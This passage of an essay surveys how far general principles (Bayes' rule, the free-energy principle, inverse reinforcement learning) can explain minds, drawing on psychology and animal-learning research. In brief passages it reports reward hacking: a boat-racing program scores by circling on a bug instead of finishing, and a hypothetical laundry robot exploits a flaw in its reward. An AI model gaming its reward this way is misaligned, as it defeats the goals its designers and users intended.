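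The averaging treats every possible lamp as equally likely, which is itself an odd prior. A mind that held it could watch the sun rise every day for a century and still give it an even chance of rising tomorrow. Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and Wilson (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, argue that the real world does not fit this prior. Fewer than one in a thousand of all possible strings of 0s and 1s of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Real data are usually much more compressible. Goldblum and colleagues also found that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated subjects, and that language models gave simple sequences higher probability even before training.

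This is the best answer to the theorem. If the same preference for simplicity suits pictures, language and tables of figures, then one general assumption can replace many specific ones, as Goyal and Bengio hoped. What counts as simple still depends on the language used to describe the data, which matters less as data accumulate but still matters to an animal that has heard only one rustle. A preference for simplicity also doesn't give the animal an estimate of how common predators are before it has any evidence, and it has nothing to do with what the animal wants.

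### The free-energy principle and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues apply a single principle, the free-energy principle, to every living thing, which makes it a good test case. They start from the fact that organisms can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of body temperature. A healthy person's temperature is usually about 37 °C, and a reading of 29 °C or 41 °C would be very rare and a sign of danger. The *surprise* of an observation *o* is −ln P(o), so rare observations have high surprise. According to the principle, organisms perceive and act in ways that keep surprise low.

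An animal cannot calculate surprise directly, because it would have to add up every possible cause of what it observes. When Chris Thornton asked what free energy added to the idea of minimising surprise, Friston (2010), in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, replied that free energy is something an animal can calculate. If *s* is a possible state of the world and q(s) is how probable the animal currently takes it to be, the free energy is

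F = Σₛ q(s) × ln [ q(s) / P(o, s) ]

F is never less than the surprise, and the two are equal when q is the posterior given by Bayes' rule. Suppose the forager's prior for "poisonous" is 0.2 and she picks a mushroom with spots. The probability of spots is 0.35, so the surprise is 1.05. If she goes on believing 0.2, F is 1.17. If she raises her belief to 0.43, as Bayes' rule requires, F falls to 1.05. Changing her belief further cannot lower F, but she can act to make later observations less surprising. A plain mushroom has a surprise of only 0.43, so she might look for a place where most mushrooms are plain.

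Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, points out that minimising free energy is equivalent to Bayesian inference if the brain can hold any belief. He adds that the Bayesian brain hypothesis does not specify any individual's priors, only how they change. So the free-energy principle leaves at least as much open as Bayes' rule does.

If organisms avoid surprise, we might expect them to find a dark, silent room and stay there. Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed this objection in 2012, in a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Friston's answer is that surprise is relative to a creature's own model of the world. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) express this in symbols in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*. Animals minimise H[S|m], the average surprise of the states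 they visit given a model *m*, rather than H[S], the average surprise without that model. For most animals, *m* includes the expectation of not starving.

Suppose a creature expects to be well fed 95 per cent of the time. Being well fed then has a surprise of 0.05, and being hungry has a surprise of 3.0. If the creature stays in the dark room, it is soon hungry all the time, and its average surprise is 3.0. Going out and being well fed half the time would lower the average to about 1.5, so the creature goes out.

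Friston's supporters think this disposes of the objection. Lundh (2026) agrees in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the book of that name by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston. Lundh cites Friston's remark that the first thing people do in a dark room is turn on the light, which resolves their uncertainty about what is there. Cave-dwelling animals, which have evolved to expect darkness, stay in the dark. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, compare the free energy principle with the principle of least action in physics. A physicist needs least action to calculate the path of a particular ball, though nobody could learn to throw a ball from it. They call their own principle "(almost) tautological" and say that a scientist commits to a falsifiable theory by specifying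 a creature's model. Seth (2020) likewise thinks the free energy principle's lasting value will lie in the testable hypotheses it leads to.

Critics can answer that the explanation now comes from the model. A cave animal and a person both minimise surprise, but the animal stays in the dark and the person turns on the light. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, quoted by Lundh, write that what distinguishes different creatures "is just their generative model". Lundh rejects the dark-room objection but concludes that psychologists need a much more detailed understanding of these models. Psychologists have long used the word "schema" for something similar, but in Lundh's view it has only ever been a placeholder.

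The model has to include goals as well as priors. In Friston's theory, wanting an outcome means expecting it, and the outcome's utility is the logarithm of its prior probability. Gershman observes that this may be ordinary decision theory "in disguise", since a theorist can choose the probabilities to match the utilities. The equation looks wrong if probability has its usual meaning, because someone born into poverty may think it very likely that they will go without things they need, even though they don't want to.

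Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that some predictions, such as those about the state of the body, are innate and have high precision, so contrary evidence hardly shifts them. A hungry animal keeps predicting a full stomach and acts to make the prediction true. Other predictions gain precision through habit, or from parents and friends. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, call this answer elegant, but it is also a list of innate and acquired goals, described as high-precision predictions.

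The philosopher Schwarz gives the example of a man reaching for a slice of pizza. In Friston's theory, the man moves because he predicts that he is already reaching. Unless something else in his mind supplies his goals, it would be "a miraculous coincidence" that he mostly predicts pleasant and useful things. The man must also keep track of where his hand really is, so he needs to represent the actual state as well as the desired one.

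Sun and Firestone (2020) asked why people dance, give to charity and ride rollercoasters, which don't obviously make the future more predictable. Schwartenbeck and colleagues can explain some of this by defining the value of a plan as its expected utility plus a bonus for the variety of outcomes it might lead to. When we like several outcomes about equally, the bonus determines which plan we choose, which would explain why people want more variety in chocolate bars than in cars. We can predict this without a full list of anyone's tastes, but we do need to know that people care more about which car they get than about which chocolate bar.

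Whether a creature changes its mind or its surroundings also depends on its priors. Bruineberg and colleagues simulated an agent that learns a route to a fixed place while its steps gradually alter the ground, much as people who cut a corner in a park wear a path across the grass. The agent and the ground settled into different patterns depending on how firmly each resisted change, which in the agent is the strength of its priors.

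So the reply answers the dark-room objection, but it leaves each creature's behaviour to be explained by that creature's priors and goals. Other principles have the same difficulty. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that a machine built to maximise an internal reward can have its own version of the dark-room problem. Its example is a laundry robot, rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes, that might exploit a flaw in that reward. We have to look at the reward to know whether the robot will do this.

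### Behaviour that a principle excludes

A principle can rule out some behaviour without determining exactly what someone will do. Under Bayes' rule, for example, the forager can't expect to become more worried about poison whether or not she sees spots, whatever her prior. If she starts with a probability of 0.2 that the mushroom is poisonous, it should rise to 0.43 if she sees spots, which has a probability of 0.35, and fall to 0.08 if she sees none, which has a probability of 0.65. The average of 0.43 and 0.08, weighted by those probabilities, is 0.2. The weighted average equals the starting probability for every prior and every kind of evidence, so a psychologist who found people regularly becoming more worried either way could conclude that they were not following Bayes' rule, without first finding out what they believed about mushrooms.

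Limits on computation can make predictions more specific still. Gershman describes a common shortcut in which a mind estimates related quantities separately, as if a person's height had no bearing on their weight. The shortcut produces systematic errors, such as conclusions that depend on the order of the evidence, and Gershman reports that researchers have found such errors in people. The philosopher Klein wants theorists to pay more attention to the brain's limits on space, speed and energy. Two theories may fit behaviour equally well even though a real brain could carry out only one.

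Natural selection also rules out many behaviours. An animal that always turns left will starve if the food is on the right, whatever it believes would happen if it turned right. Where one mushroom in five is poisonous, selection should favour foragers who eat only the plain ones. A biologist who knew the forest and the losses could predict this without examining any foragers. But any prior between 1/13 and 3/7 produces the same behaviour, so this selection would let the foragers' priors vary within that range. The variation would start to matter if the poisonous kind spread. After the same few bad meals, a forager who began near 3/7 might stop eating mushrooms while one who began near 1/13 carried on. General principles and a survey of the environment are therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of animals whose surroundings have long been stable.

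### The dispute over Bayesian psychology

Psychologists have had much the same argument about their own models. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2011) criticised attempts to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, without any account of how the mind works. They compared these attempts to behaviourism, which also ignored what happens inside the head. They argued that Bayes' rule is trivial in itself, and that the substance of a Bayesian model is in its hypotheses and priors, which modellers seldom based on measurements of the environment. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis (2012) were harsher in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, complaining that modellers could adjust the priors, likelihoods and utilities until almost any behaviour looked optimal, and that simpler non-Bayesian theories usually predicted the data just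 as well.

The complete class theorem gives this complaint some mathematical support, because it implies that nearly every sensible rule is optimal for some prior. Finding a prior that makes people's behaviour optimal is therefore not much of an achievement. Endress used the same freedom to choose assumptions, reversing a model's prediction about infants and squeaky balls by changing one of them.

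Nick Chater and colleagues (2011) answered Jones and Love in *The Imaginary Fundamentalists*, denying that Bayesian psychologists held the extreme view. In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs*, Thomas Griffiths, Chater and two colleagues (2012) defended the Bayesian approach against Bowers and Davis as a framework for building models, and argued that critics should judge that framework against specific alternatives. This is fair, since theorists who use neural networks also have plenty to adjust. But if experiments test only particular models, they always test the rule together with some assumption about what people believe and want.

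Modellers can meet the complaint by measuring the prior from real-world data before they look at what people do. Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum (2006) had already done this in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*. They asked people to predict quantities such as a film's total takings, given what it had earned so far, and a man's lifespan, given his current age. They took the priors from records of real films and lifespans. Film takings vary enormously, so the best guess is to multiply the amount so far by a constant. Lifespans cluster around a typical value, so the best guess for a young man hardly depends on his age. People's typical answers followed both patterns, which come from applying the same rule to different priors.

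The result may be weaker evidence about individual minds than it seems. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei (2008) showed that a crowd could produce similar typical answers even if each person remembered only a couple of films and used a crude rule of thumb. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people collectively know roughly how films and lifespans vary than that each person applies Bayes' rule.

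Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people how long a pharaoh would reign, given how long he had already ruled. The answers had the right general pattern but were too high. The psychologists still treated people as Bayesian, and concluded that they believe pharaohs reigned for longer than they did. That is quite plausible, but it could not have been derived from Bayes' rule alone.

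## Can priors and goals be worked out from behaviour?

Griffiths and Tenenbaum inferred a prior from people's behaviour when they concluded that people overestimate how long pharaohs reigned. They could do this because they assumed that people follow Bayes' rule and try to guess well. An observer who makes no such assumptions may never find out what a mind expects or wants, however long they watch it.

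### An exact tie

The wary animal in the grass had a prior of 0.5 for a predator and an L of 3, and the vulnerable one had a prior of 0.1 and an L of 19. Both ran from a rustle and fed in silence, and they would agree about every other sound as well. Let the evidence ratio *r* be the probability of a sound when a predator is near, divided by its probability when none is. It is 4 for the rustle and 0.25 for silence. If *q* is the prior and *c* is the loss from running, which has been 1 so far, an animal runs when

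r > c(1 − q) / (q(L − c))

For the wary animal the right-hand side is 0.5 / (0.5 × 2), and for the vulnerable one it is 0.9 / (0.1 × 18). Both equal 0.5, so the two animals would run from the same sounds, however many an observer played them. An animal with a prior of 0.2 and an L of 8 would also run from the same sounds, because 0.8 / (0.2 × 8) is 0.5 too.

The observer can tell the two animals apart by making them lose more when they run. If *c* doubles, the wary animal runs only when *r* is above 2, while the vulnerable one runs when *r* is above about 1.06. A sound with an *r* of 1.5 now drives away only the vulnerable animal.

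This works only if the observer knows how the change affected the animal's *c* and L. A heavy collar makes running more tiring, but it may also make the animal easier to catch. If L doubles along with *c*, both thresholds return to 0.5 and the observer again can't tell the two animals apart. A wrong estimate can be worse. Suppose the collar raises the cost of running by 60 per cent and leaves L alone, so that the wary animal's threshold is 1.14. An observer who believes that the cost has doubled will calculate that the animal has a prior of 0.2 and an L of 9, and those values will fit everything it did before and after getting the collar.

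### Any goal fits any behaviour

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a machine observes behaviour and infers the reward behind it. Engineers would like machines to learn what people want this way, because hand-written rewards can go wrong. For example, one program never finished the course in a boat-racing game because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles.

Most methods assume that people do what is best for their goals, apart from random slips. Since people also make systematic mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without knowing how rational a person is. They describe the person with a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains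 all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the *policy*, meaning what the person does in every situation, then

p(R) = π

The observer knows π and has to find p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can by assuming the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing.

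Their first theorem, which has a one-line proof, is that every goal is compatible with every pattern of behaviour. Any reward function, even one that rewards the person for being miserable, can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the person's actual behaviour, π. Together, the two account for everything the person does.

That planner is absurd, but there are others. Here are five explanations of an animal that feeds in silence and runs from a rustle.

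| Planner | What the animal wants |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the lowest expected loss | To eat and stay alive |
| Feeds in silence and runs from rustles, whatever its goal | Nothing |
| Takes whichever action scores highest at once | To feed in silence and run from rustles, for their own sake |
| Takes whichever action scores lowest at once | To do anything except feed in silence and run from rustles |
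| Takes the action with the highest expected loss | To go hungry and be eaten |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three explanations in the middle degenerate. In each, either the planner or the goal is just a copy of the behaviour.

Scientists who have too many explanations usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and argue in three steps that this does not help:

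1. A program that describes any fitting pair can generate the behaviour with a little extra code, which applies the planner to the reward. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A program that describes the behaviour can generate each degenerate pair with a little extra code. It takes very few lines, for instance, to award a point for whatever the person does. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
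3. A sensible pair is probably more complex, because it has to specify exactly how irrational the person is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include the size of that effect for each product and each person.

The third step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it only as a conjecture. The shortest description of someone's behaviour may already derive it from their goals, in which case the sensible explanation need be no longer than the degenerate ones. But the explanations would then only tie again on length.

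The problem of the opposite goal doesn't depend on the third step. We can turn the first explanation in the table into the last by reversing both the goal and the planner, which takes a few characters of code. The two reversals cancel out, so the predicted behaviour stays the same. A preference for simple explanations therefore gives us almost no reason to think that the animal wants to live, rather than that it wants to die and always acts against that goal. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes no difference. A programmer could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest, but would first have to know which explanation that was, and the language might be as contrived as the one that makes AIXI always turn left.

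All five explanations predict the same behaviour, so someone who only wants to predict the animal doesn't have to choose between them. The choice matters to anyone who wants to help. If a manipulative advertisement leads a man to buy a watch, a machine that assumes he is rational will infer that he wanted the watch, and may show him more advertisements of the same kind. Another machine might infer that the advertisement overrode what he wanted, and explain all of his purchases just as well.

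### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody can derive these from observations alone. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Lewis gave his interpreter of Karl two such assumptions, Charity and Rationalization.

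The same action can serve opposite goals, and knowledge of the brain might seem enough to tell which goal is behind it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win a large pot, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. If we could look inside Alice and found a procedure that estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, we would conclude that she wants money.

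To do this, we would have to know that a certain process in her head is an estimate of her chances. In a program, we might learn this from the programmer's labels, but neurons have no labels, and neither do the units of the artificial networks that researchers now search for goals. Suppose neuroscientists find that an animal's brain assigns a number to each action and that a circuit then selects the lowest. They could call the number a loss and conclude that the animal is sensible, but they could also call it a reward and conclude that the animal perversely picks the worst action. In the loneliness experiments, researchers saw that mice avoided a chamber where certain neurons were active, and inferred that those neurons make isolation unpleasant. They are very probably right, but they had to assume that mice avoid what they dislike.

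Evolution is a less promising source. Biologists could try to work out the human planner from the environments of people's ancestors, by assuming that natural selection made their apparent mistakes optimal there. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely difficult, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are much the same as evolution's. Selection also acts on what animals do, so it can't favour an animal that wants to live and plans well over one that wants to die but plans so perversely that it does the same things in every situation.

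We could also ask people. Their answers are useful evidence, but they are behaviour too, and someone has to decide when to believe them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people described their own values differently when interviewers changed the order of the questions. In another study, people disagreed about which of two choices between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

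All three sources become much more useful once we assume that minds mostly act in favour of their goals. Hardly anyone would dispute this assumption. It rules out the animal that wants nothing and both of the perverse ones, but not the animal that runs from rustles for the sake of running, because that animal is perfectly rational. This last explanation is more plausible than it seems, because if Minsky was right that there is no survival instinct, an animal might well run from rustles without wanting anything further.

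Ordinary cases cause more trouble in practice. A man who says he wants to write a novel but watches television every evening may prefer television, or he may want to write and be bad at getting started. Some researchers have written programs that infer people's preferences and their short-sightedness together. The programs can do this because the researchers specified in advance which kinds of mistake to look for.

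### Measuring priors and costs

Experimenters avoid much of this trouble by choosing a simple task, telling people what to aim for and controlling what they see. In *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, Körding and Wolpert (2004) asked ten people to reach for a target 20 cm away without seeing their hands. A cursor represented the finger, but the experimenters shifted it to the right by an amount that varied between trials, with a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway to the target, the cursor appeared for a tenth of a second, either as a clear dot or as a cloud with one of two degrees of blur. On some trials it did not appear. After 1,000 practice trials, people aimed 0.97 cm to the left of the target when the cursor stayed hidden. They had learned the average shift almost exactly, though all of them said afterwards that they had not noticed any shift.

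Someone who does get a glimpse should combine it with this prior. To make the average squared error as small as possible, they should estimate the shift as

estimate = 1 cm + w × (seen shift − 1 cm), where w = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₛ²)

Here σₚ is the standard deviation of the prior and σₛ is the standard deviation of the errors people make in seeing the cursor. From people's responses, Körding and Wolpert inferred that σₛ was 0.36 cm for the clear dot, 0.67 cm for the smaller blur and 0.8 cm for the larger one. A person who sees a shift of 2 cm should therefore estimate it at 1.66 cm with the clear dot, 1.36 cm with the smaller blur and 1.28 cm with the larger one.

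People relied more on the prior as the blur increased. If they had simply corrected for what they saw, blur would have made their aim less consistent but would not have changed it on average. If they had learned by trial and error how much to correct for each shift they saw, without knowing how reliable their eyes were, they would have corrected by the same proportion at every level of blur, because the experimenters showed them where they had ended up only on trials with the clear dot. Hewitson, Sowman and Kaplan (2018) replicated the main findings.

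Körding and Wolpert estimated σₛ by assuming that people had learned the prior's true width of 0.5 cm. They needed an assumption because *w* depends only on the ratio of σₛ to σₚ, so someone with a prior twice as wide and eyesight twice as poor would make the same correction on average. They then used σₛ to reconstruct each person's prior. The reconstructions closely resembled the true prior, but this tests the prior's shape better than its width. They would have liked to measure people's eyesight separately, but they point out that even someone new to the task would combine what they see with a "natural, but unknown, prior".

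Körding and Wolpert's *Probabilistic Inference in Human Sensorimotor Processing* also shows this natural prior. The shifts in its experiment clustered around two values, one on each side. At first people mostly ignored the cursor, as though they were sure it was where their finger was. Over 4,000 trials their average error fell from 1.97 cm to 0.84 cm, and most came to behave as if they expected two clusters. A group with three clusters learned the pattern only in part. Turnham, Braun and Wolpert (2011), in *Inferring Visuomotor Priors for Sensorimotor Learning*, measured a prior that people bring to such tasks. People expect visual distortions to resemble rotations until they have had enough experience of other kinds.

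All of this assumes the goal, since the formula is correct only for someone who wants to minimise squared error. According to *Interference and Shaping in Sensorimotor Adaptations with Rewards*, models with that goal tend to penalise large errors too heavily. In *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) infer the goal along with the prior. They train a neural network to calculate the best action for many combinations of prior, cost and noise, then search for the combinations that best explain what a person did.

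Straub and colleagues ran into the same problem as Körding and Wolpert. Even with simulated data and an exact formula for the best action, they could not recover both the width of the prior and the sensory noise, so they had to fix the noise at its true value. Priors and costs were also hard to separate. A player who keeps sliding a puck short of its target may expect targets to be close, or may think it worse to overshoot than to undershoot. When they simulated 100 such players, knowing either the priors or the costs made their estimates of the other more accurate.

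Their solution is to vary how clearly people can see. Suppose one player expects targets at about 2 metres and gives what she sees a weight of 0.7. When the target is at 3 metres, she aims at 2.7 (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2). Another player correctly expects targets at about 3 metres but aims 10% short to save effort, so he also aims at 2.7. If the experimenter blurs the target until the first player gives what she sees a weight of 0.4, she will aim at 2.4 metres, while the second will still aim at 2.7. Straub and colleagues simulated an experiment of this kind and found that 45 trials at each of two levels of blur separated the prior from the cost of effort much better than 90 trials at one level. Blur would not have separated the two animals in the grass, whose choice between running and staying reveals much less than a distance does. Both have the same threshold for the evidence ratio, so they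 would make the same choice after any sound, however faint.

The method gave mixed results with real people. Straub and colleagues tried seven cost functions on data from three tasks, and describe one person from each. Someone throwing bean bags at targets between 0.9 and 3.4 metres away threw too far at near targets and not far enough at distant ones. Under all seven cost functions, this person seemed to expect targets close to the true average distance of 2.15 metres. For a person sliding a puck, the researchers could not tell from the data which cost function was right, and the prior remained very uncertain. For a person producing a set amount of force, the inferred prior depended heavily on the cost function, so assuming the wrong goal would have meant attributing the wrong expectations to that person.

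Changing the environment can also separate a prior from the way the senses encode the world. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) examines why people tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. In data from 86 people who judged what percentage of dots were a certain colour, Tong and colleagues found that people distinguish percentages most finely near 0 and 100. They then ran an experiment in which the percentages clustered around two values. People's priors changed to match, but they still distinguished percentages most finely near 0 and 100. Tong and colleagues obtained this result by assuming that people minimise squared error, so they too fixed the goal in order to infer the prior and the encoding.

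### How people read one another

In everyday life, people infer goals within seconds, without explicit calculation. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) discuss a woman who walks down a street, then suddenly turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or finished an errand such as posting a letter, or she may just be behaving erratically. Baker and colleagues propose that people weigh such explanations by considering how a roughly rational person with each goal would have acted, then applying Bayes' rule.

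If people step towards their goal 90 per cent of the time and away from it 10 per cent of the time, someone who wanted to reach the bank all along would take three steps towards the bakery and then three towards the bank with a probability of 0.9³ × 0.1³, or about 0.0007. For someone who wanted to reach the bakery but changed her mind halfway, the probability is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. If one walk in a hundred includes a change of mind at that point, a change of mind is about seven times as likely as a series of slips. If only one in a thousand does, slips are more likely. An errand at the bakery would explain her steps as well as a change of mind would, so the choice between those two depends entirely on how common we think each one is.

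Baker and colleagues tested the idea by showing people animated figures moving through simple mazes and asking what a figure's goal was, what it had been earlier and where the figure would go next. The answers fitted the model closely, and people seemed able to reason about more than one kind of goal, including goals that change. The model has the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs. It assumes the planner is roughly rational, and Baker and colleagues say that it also needs "strong priors" about goals. Liu and Spelke (2016) say that by the age of five, children already assume that people act to gain as much as they can with the least effort.

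Psychologists and philosophers disagree about where people keep these assumptions. In one account, the "theory" theory, we have an unspoken theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and we apply it to others. In the other, we use our own minds to simulate other people's. Gordon defends simulation in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, arguing in part that a brain that can already plan its own actions doesn't need to store a separate theory of planning.

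In Gordon's example, we expect a person with a puddle in their path to walk round it. If we are applying a rule that people avoid puddles, we probably got it from our own dislike of wet feet, since most of us have never studied how people behave around puddles. We have no rule for whether a sprinter would lose time by going round a puddle on the track. Gordon thinks we answer by imagining the race and consulting our own conflicting desires. We begin by attributing all our own beliefs and desires to the other person, and correct these attributions when our predictions fail.

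The maze experiments do not settle the matter, because Baker and colleagues grant that simulation would explain their results equally well. Some evidence supports the idea that we save effort by treating others as if they shared our view of the world. In *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026) simulated observers who had to predict which of three boxes someone would search for a hidden item. The observers always knew where the item was, but the searcher might not have seen it go in, or might have missed a later move. When false beliefs were rare, observers who could take in only a little information did best by recording whether the searcher knew where the item was, rather than what the searcher believed.

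This shortcut fails when the searcher has a false belief, a situation in which children under four and other primates also often make mistakes. It also fails if someone takes the item out while the searcher is away and then puts it back in the same box. The searcher's belief is still true, but the observer now treats them as ignorant. Chimpanzees and rhesus macaques make this mistake too. The match with children is looser, since young children usually expect the searcher to look where the item really is, whereas the simulated observers had hardly any idea where the searcher would look. When Quillien and Taylor-Davies ran simulations in which observers did not already know where the item was, the shortcut was no longer worth taking, because it saves effort only by letting observers reuse what they already know.

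### Using a goal without knowing it

If Gordon is right, we constantly use our own priors and goals to make sense of other people, though we may be unable to say what they are. Roush (2016), in *Simulation and Understanding Other Minds*, argues that this can still be understanding. A person who reads a thermometer knows that it is cold outside but doesn't understand why, because nothing in their head corresponds to the cold front that caused it. In her view, to understand why something happens, we need inner states that depend on one another the way the real causes do. These states need not be beliefs or anything we could put into words. An experienced operator may understand a machine through the feel of the controls.

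A spectator who imagines being the sprinter partly passes this test. If she imagines a dry track, her imagined sprinter runs straight on, as the real one would. But the real sprinter's dislike of wet shoes also helps cause the swerve, and nothing in her head varies with it, because she uses her own dislike instead. If he enjoys puddles, her imagined sprinter will still swerve. By Roush's standard, she understands how his situation affects him better than she understands him. This supports the view that nobody understands a mind without its priors and goals, but it also weakens that requirement, because she can use the correct priors and goals without being able to list them. However, she cannot tell when the ones she uses will stop being correct.

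Predictions made by imagining being someone else should fail more often as minds become less like ours. People can allow for some of the difference. In *Mental inference*, Burger and Jara-Ettinger found that people who watched short videos of moving figures could accurately judge a figure's mental capacities within a few seconds. Unfamiliar expectations and desires are harder to allow for, because a failed prediction doesn't show which of the two to change. Someone who imagines being an animal in the grass, and then sees it run from sounds she would ignore, can imagine being more worried about predators or being slower on her feet. Either explanation fits everything she has seen. With another person she would seldom need to choose, because that person would probably be much like her in both respects. With an animal she has never met, she has to guess, and she may not find out that she guessed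 wrong until something makes it harder for the animal to run.

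## How much is built in: evidence from animals and infants

Behaviourist psychologists thought they could predict and control animals without guessing what the animals expected or wanted. For much of the twentieth century they looked for laws of learning that would hold for any signal, any action and any species. Because they took these laws to be universal, they expected to discover them by studying rats pressing levers and pigeons pecking keys. Their programme is probably the clearest test so far of the idea that a few general principles are enough to understand a mind.

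Gradowski, in *From fringe to mainstream*, quotes Ivan Pavlov's view that an experimenter could turn any natural phenomenon, including any sight, sound or smell, into a signal. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, quotes Clark Hull, who assumed that all mammals behave "according to the same set of primary laws", and B. F. Skinner, who expected rats and people to differ only in complexity and in language. Skinner also had a good objection to explaining behavior by instinct. If "nest-building instinct" is only a name for the fact that certain birds build nests, it cannot explain why they build them.

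### The raccoon and the pigs

Keller and Marian Breland, two of Skinner's former students, ran a business that trained animals for zoos, shop displays and television commercials. They used the standard method, giving an animal food when it did what they wanted. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. Their first report had been entirely optimistic, but their paper *The Misbehavior of Organisms* describes what later went wrong.

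The Brelands wanted a raccoon to put coins in a piggy bank. It soon learned to pick up a coin, but it was slow to let go, and would rub the coin against the inside of the container and pull it out again. When it had to deposit two coins for each reward, it sometimes spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the container. It rubbed the coins more and more even though this earned it nothing, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

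Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a bank, and for weeks or months they did this briskly. Then pig after pig began to drop the coin on the way, root it along with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and did not earn enough food. Making the pigs hungrier only made them root more.

The rubbing and rooting took effort and delayed the food, whereas behaviourists would have expected an animal to settle on whatever brought food soonest for the least effort. The Brelands noticed that each species had drifted towards what it does with food in the wild. Raccoons rub crayfish, which may remove the shell, and pigs root in the ground. Some chickens that had learned to peck toy capsules off a slide began to seize them and pound them on the floor, as they might an insect. This almost always started only once the capsules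 were rolling. The Brelands called this drift towards natural feeding behaviour "instinctive drift". They concluded that nobody can adequately understand, predict or control the behaviour of a species without knowing its instincts, its evolutionary history and its place in nature.

That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. They chose their examples from the failures, and most of their animals performed well enough to sustain their business. Only about a fifth of the chickens failed with the capsules. Psychologists have since proposed that once an animal learns that a coin leads to food, it begins to treat the coin as food, which interferes with the action the trainer is rewarding. If they are right, one principle explains why both raccoons and pigs drift, though a trainer would still have to find out that pigs root and raccoons rub.

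### Taste with illness, light with shock

John Garcia was studying the effects of low doses of radiation when he noticed that his rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water bottles were plastic, than in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. He suspected that the plastic gave the water a taste, which the rats had come to associate with feeling ill.

In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave thirsty rats a spout that delivered sweet water and set off a light and a noise with each lick. They then made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks to the feet. Afterwards they tested the rats' reactions to the taste separately from their reactions to the light and noise.

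| What came with the water in the test | Rats that had been ill | Rats that had been shocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet taste | strong aversion | little aversion |
| Light and noise | little aversion | strong aversion |

The reversal can't be explained by rats noticing tastes more than lights, or by illness being a worse punishment than shock. A behaviourist could have offered the first explanation if the experiment had included only illness, and the second if it had included only the taste. The rats seemed to choose which signal to blame according to what had happened to them, which should not happen if any signal can be linked to any consequence.

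However, Garcia and Koelling had no control groups, as Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. The rats may not have learned any association. Instead, illness might make a rat warier of unfamiliar tastes for a while, and shock might make it warier of unfamiliar lights and sounds. Miller and Domjan found in 1981 that both effects occur, although they do not last long.

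They then designed an experiment to rule out such wariness as the explanation. Each rat licked a spout once and got either a flash of light or a sweet taste. The experimenters then gave some rats an injection that made them ill, others a shock, and a control group a harmless injection. The next day they shocked the rats that had been ill and made the shocked rats ill, so that both groups had experienced illness and shock. When tested four days later, the rats almost completely avoided the light if it had come just before a shock, and the taste if it had come just before illness. They showed no sign of having learned to link the light with illness or the taste with a shock.

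Adult rats might have learned from experience that stomach trouble tends to follow meals. Domjan and his colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with pups, first five days old and then one day old. Pups that young cannot see or hear, so the experimenters replaced the light with the feel of a cardboard floor. Illness put the pups off the sweet taste and not the cardboard, while shock did the reverse. A one-day-old rat has had hardly any chance to learn what causes what, so this is strong evidence that the bias is built in. However, Domjan counts fewer than a dozen studies with the full design, among about three thousand on taste aversion.

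### Preparedness and its critics

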